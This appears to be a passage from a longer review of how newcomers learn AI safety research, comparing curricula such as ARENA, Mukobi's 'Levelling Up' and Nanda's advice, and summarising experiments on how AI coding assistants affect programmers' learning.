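The main objection to long curricula is that they delay research. A student who follows all seven levels part-time could wait more than a year before trying any research, and might then discover that they dislike it. In the guide, Mukobi answered that learners should pick from the lists, return to earlier levels when they need to, and move on once other work would teach them more. Mukobi later warned against too much studying and put more weight on projects, but the 2024 post still includes "Levelling Up" among curricula that "seem good". Nanda and Smith similarly think that Hilton's curriculum covers more than people strictly need, but that parts of it are probably a good use of time.

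### More mathematics for theorists

Nearly all of this advice is for people who will run experiments. A writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argued in mid-2024 that it leaves out people who want to prove things about AI systems. In summer 2023, the writer had used a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to take a University of Illinois course on the mathematics of machine learning. The course had about 40 recorded lectures, homework, exams and two short programming projects. It cost $1,272 for undergraduates and $1,530 for graduates, but the lectures are free to watch.

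The course helped the writer to follow papers that use ideas such as PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". This theory asks how many examples a program needs before anyone can trust what it has learned. Suppose a program chooses among |H| possible rules, at least one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits all m of its examples. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases will fit m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any such bad rule fits them all is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

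m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Ng, fast.ai and Karpathy teach learners to measure a model's error on test data. A theorist needs practice with proofs to get a guarantee that covers every rule the program might have picked. For example, if the program picks from 1,000 rules, 231 random examples are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that any rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most 5%.

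But the writer was hesitant to recommend the course to beginners. Another student, who had a linguistics degree and had worked on language software for a government agency, found it too difficult and dropped out. The writer worried that such students would conclude they were unsuited to AI safety as a whole, when they might do well in experimental work. The writer earned an A but also found the course hard, took this as a sign of being a poor fit for theory, and in May 2024 began a programming curriculum to try experimental research.

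The writer argues for more mathematics but still advises most newcomers to start with programming, basic probability and linear algebra, and deep learning. The exception is people who enjoy proofs. The writer suggests that newcomers find out whether they do by reading a 30-minute introduction to proof writing before paying for a course. The post contains no later note of a change of mind.

### Three points in dispute

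Some of these disagreements disappear once a newcomer has chosen between policy, theory and experiments. For people heading into experimental research, three remain.

Mukobi's levels and Hilton's curriculum have learners rebuild known systems, on the assumption that this will make them better at studying new ones. Nanda thinks learners should turn to projects within a month, because exercises don't teach them to choose a question or doubt a result. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant, suggests replacing the bootcamp's exercises with week-long research sprints.

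Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, but still tells readers to make finding a mentor a major priority. Mukobi warns that following "Levelling Up" alone would be "extremely difficult" and advises readers to find a mentor and people to study with. In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, an ARENA graduate expects people who study the materials alone to be slower than participants, who program in pairs for six or seven hours a day.

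**Whether writing code by hand still matters.** Mukobi predicted in 2024 that engineering skills would matter less as AI got better at programming, and described a friend without a computer science degree who joined MATS, a research mentoring programme, in 2023 and did very well with GPT-4 writing most of their code. Mukobi still thought people needed to understand deep learning to decide which experiments to run. Nanda wants researchers to use AI heavily for code, but tells learners not to copy and paste answers to exercises, and recommends rewriting key experiments by hand if AI wrote most of the original code. Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, have made the question more pressing. Willison (2026) reported Geoffrey Litt's argument, from a talk, that people need to understand an agent's code well enough to keep contributing ideas.

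## Evidence on the points in dispute

No study seems to have compared fast.ai, Zero to Hero, Ng's courses and 3Blue1Brown by how well their students later did in safety research. Surveys of later success start with people at a later stage of training. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that 68% of the research programme's alumni had published alignment research during or since their time there, but the survey didn't compare the courses they took beforehand. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the testimony of people who have run or attended training programmes and from experiments on other kinds of learner.

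### Whether exercises carry over to research

An ARENA exercise is small, has a correct answer and comes with tests that check whether participants' code works. Researchers, however, have to choose an experiment, set up the computing for it and interpret an unclear result. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the exercises therefore don't teach the skills new researchers most lack.

Under the proposal, an optional opening week would cover working habits, such as coding with AI, estimating how many GPUs an experiment needs, and managing a project. Participants would then do a week-long project in each of three areas: interpretability, evaluations, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They would spend a fourth week on a topic of their choice or on improving open-source software. Applicants would learn ARENA's existing material in advance and take a test on it.

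James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA's programme, replied in the comments that such sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew the material, but that these people are hard to find because people generally struggle to get through it by themselves. He added that newcomers already have many research programmes to choose from and fewer that teach skills. Another commenter expected participants to spend part of each week relearning the topic, so the organisers would have to supply projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals.

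The proposer answered that most people who get into ARENA are already halfway to being researchers and could manage a sprint without the exercises. This is true of some, since eight of the 26 people who finished the mid-2026 round had already worked or done research in AI safety. But on average the group rated its PyTorch skills at only 4.3 out of 10 on arrival, which suggests that many would have spent a first sprint struggling with PyTorch.

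One ARENA graduate who went on to complete MATS sided with the proposer. They enjoyed the exercises but didn't think the exercises had made much difference to their research, and thought the most valuable parts, mainly how transformers work, would fit into a week. The confidence, contacts and time spent around researchers helped them more. They still thought most people in AI safety would be better off attending ARENA than not.

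The proposer also listed skills that ARENA has little or no time to teach. One is tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Participants mostly use the values they are given, so they get little practice in working out whether a bad setting is stopping a model from learning. Others are collecting and cleaning data, choosing graphics processors and managing a cluster of them. Ng's courses and fast.ai cover some of this, so good programmers have a reason to take a first course even though ARENA doesn't require one.

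A more serious charge is that ARENA mainly signals ability, so that a place on it shows other programmes that someone is promising, whatever they learn there. The person who made this charge cited as evidence that many participants had already done safety research, and that at least four graduates of ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, had gone on to selective fellowships. That person suspected that the four would have had a good chance anyway, since all these programmes select for similar qualities.

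Hindmarch instead took the ARBOx record as a sign that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. ARENA had also studied borderline applicants in unpublished work and found that attending had an effect. People who only just got in and people who only just missed out should be about equally able, so a later difference between them probably comes from the programme. But those who got in received both the teaching and a line on their CV, and Hindmarch accepted that the comparison can't separate their effects. One way to do so would be to give both groups the same short research task some months later and have it marked by people who don't know who attended.

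James Lester, who is president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative and has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, called the signalling story "at best incomplete". ARBOx participants gave an average score of 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that the programme had helped them develop technical skills, and much lower scores to statements about signalling. Lester warned that such self-reports can mislead, and was running a six-month follow-up. People may also be reluctant to say that they came for the CV.

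Job outcomes don't resolve the dispute either. Six participants in ARENA's mid-2026 round had full-time safety jobs lined up when it ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted directly from taking part.

The argument for sprints is convincing for people who can already write and train a transformer, but much weaker for everyone else. Lester would like the sprints to run as a next step after ARENA, which also fits Nanda's advice to start small projects after about a month of basics. ARENA's mid-2026 round included a hackathon as well as the usual project week, and participants liked having two chances to do their own research.

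### Learning alone

The most detailed figures come from ARENA's eighth round, which ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous round. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Twelve of them held or were working towards a doctorate, so they were not typical beginners.

ARENA asked participants to rate their skills out of 10 at the start and end of the programme. It also asked how long they would have needed to reach the same level on their own. The programme spent one week on each topic in the table.

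| Topic | Average rating before | Average rating after | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The average rating for PyTorch rose from 4.3 to 7.0. Participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the material alone add up to 9.6 weeks. The teaching took four weeks, so they thought they had learned about 2.4 times as fast as they would have alone. The estimate for interpretability was 3.5 weeks two rounds earlier and has since fallen. ARENA doesn't explain the fall, though better AI tutors may have contributed to it.

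ARENA had no comparison group, so the ratings can't show how much of the improvement it caused. If similar people studying at home had gone from 5.7 to 7.0 in fundamentals over the same five weeks, ARENA would have added 1.0 point rather than 2.3. The estimates of how long studying alone would have taken are meant to fill this gap, but they are guesses, because the participants didn't study alone.

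Self-ratings can also change without any change in skill. If someone rates their PyTorch skill at 4, later realises it was really 5, and finishes at 7, they have gained two points, not three. Most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority had underestimated themselves and two had overestimated. In the seventh round, ARENA found roughly equal numbers of people who had rated themselves too high, too low and accurately. Ratings of specific tasks are probably more reliable. Confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and by then participants had spent a day building GPT-2.

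People can be wrong about which kind of teaching works better for them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with active teaching in large introductory college physics courses. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". A survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* also found that fewer students felt they had learned a great deal in classes with a lot of group activity (67.5%) than in classes with little (77%).

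Unlike the physics students, medical students in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. ARENA's participants resemble the medical students more than the physics students, so their ratings may be fairly reliable. The physics result matters more for a beginner at home, who may feel they have learned more from a polished video than from an afternoon stuck on a bug, and so choose more videos.

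Many people who study alone may find it hardest to keep going. One participant thought ARENA had not taught the material much faster than solo study would have, but had provided "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. Free online courses are known for low completion rates, and ARENA's materials are longer and harder than most. A commenter on the sprint proposal calculated that a disciplined person doing one day of the material every two weeks would need most of a year to finish.

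The ARENA graduate who wrote a guide to studying the materials alone suggests a cheap test of readiness:

1. Do enough of the preparatory material to be able to move on, which will take more than a day.
2. Do ARENA's day on image networks. Anyone who can finish it can probably manage the rest alone.
3. To be sure, do the day on building a transformer from scratch.

Learners can use how long each day takes them to decide whether the whole curriculum is worth it. The image networks are a sensible choice because learners build them by fitting small modules into larger ones, which is also how they will build a transformer. The two days don't show whether someone will still be working in the third month. The graduate attended in person, already knew many of the concepts, and offered the test as an opinion.

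The guide also tells solo learners to skip a good deal of material, including a day on ray tracing and a section on training across several processors. It also lets them skip the day on backpropagation and treat the method as a black box, although the graduate considers it conceptually important. Learners who have built micrograd in Karpathy's course would lose little by skipping that day. For important exercises, the guide recommends looking at the solution only when stuck, and then only for the missing piece. Deco, who has written about working through ARENA's fundamentals, similarly advises going slowly on foundations and faster on everything else.

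### Writing code by hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

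The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, or about 15 percentage points. The gap is large either way, at about 0.74 standard deviations, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

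The groups differed most on debugging. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think this practice fixing errors explains much of the difference.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
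|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

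These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked good questions may have been the stronger programmers. Still, the people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who worked without AI. Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, so copying out Karpathy's code as he writes it, without first trying to work out the next line, may teach no more than pasting it would.

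The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to do more harm, since agents require even less work from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their code and added features to it without the agent.

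The agent users did better on the original game but understood their code much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They were not much better at adding features, even though they started from better code. Those who reviewed the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but still less than the average chatbot user. With the agent, novices produced code as accurate as experts' but understood less of it, so prior knowledge still mattered. Most of the students still preferred the agent.

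The harm is less clear over longer periods. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. Students who had learned with AI did 0.14 standard deviations better in exams, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true effect could be zero or slightly harmful. Nearly all the benefit came from studies that let students use AI in the exam, where the gain was 0.76. Without AI in the exam, the effect was −0.06. The studies date from 2023 to 2025, before most students had capable agents.

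AI tools designed for teaching may help learners more than ordinary assistants do. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used one gained 0.56 standard deviations more than learners with an ordinary assistant. Its advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and argues that AI holds people back when it replaces practice but may speed up learning when it supports practice. Yao's results also suggest that supervised contests without AI can reveal large differences in skill between programmers who submit the same AI-assisted work. The study is observational, so other differences between the programmers may explain part of the pattern.

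None of these experiments involved safety researchers, but the weakness in debugging matters for them because research code can be wrong without crashing. For example, PyTorch adds each new gradient to the one already stored, so a training loop has to clear the old gradients before every step. In the earlier model y = wx + b, the first step had a gradient of 8 for w and moved w from 3 to 2.92. The second gradient should be 7.2, which moves w to 2.848. If the code doesn't clear the first gradient, PyTorch uses the sum, 15.2, and w falls to 2.768. No error message appears, and the loss at first falls faster than it should, but later steps overshoot the answer. A coding agent is unlikely to make such a well-known mistake, but the mistakes in a new kind of experiment are less familiar, and the researcher may be the only one in a position to notice that a result looks too good.

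The ARENA graduate who had gone on to MATS concluded instead that agents can now handle most of the detail in ARENA's exercises fairly safely. That is reasonable for someone who, like this graduate, already knows the underlying material. A commenter on the solo-study guide made a suggestion that is more useful for people still learning, which was to have a language model add the code that logs results and draws charts, glance over its output, and spend the time saved on the important code. In an exercise on transformers, the learner would write the attention mechanism and have the language model plot the loss curve.

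Researchers also need to learn to work with agents. When ARENA asked its mid-2026 participants what it should add, the most frequent requests included coding with agents, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, and more on AI control.
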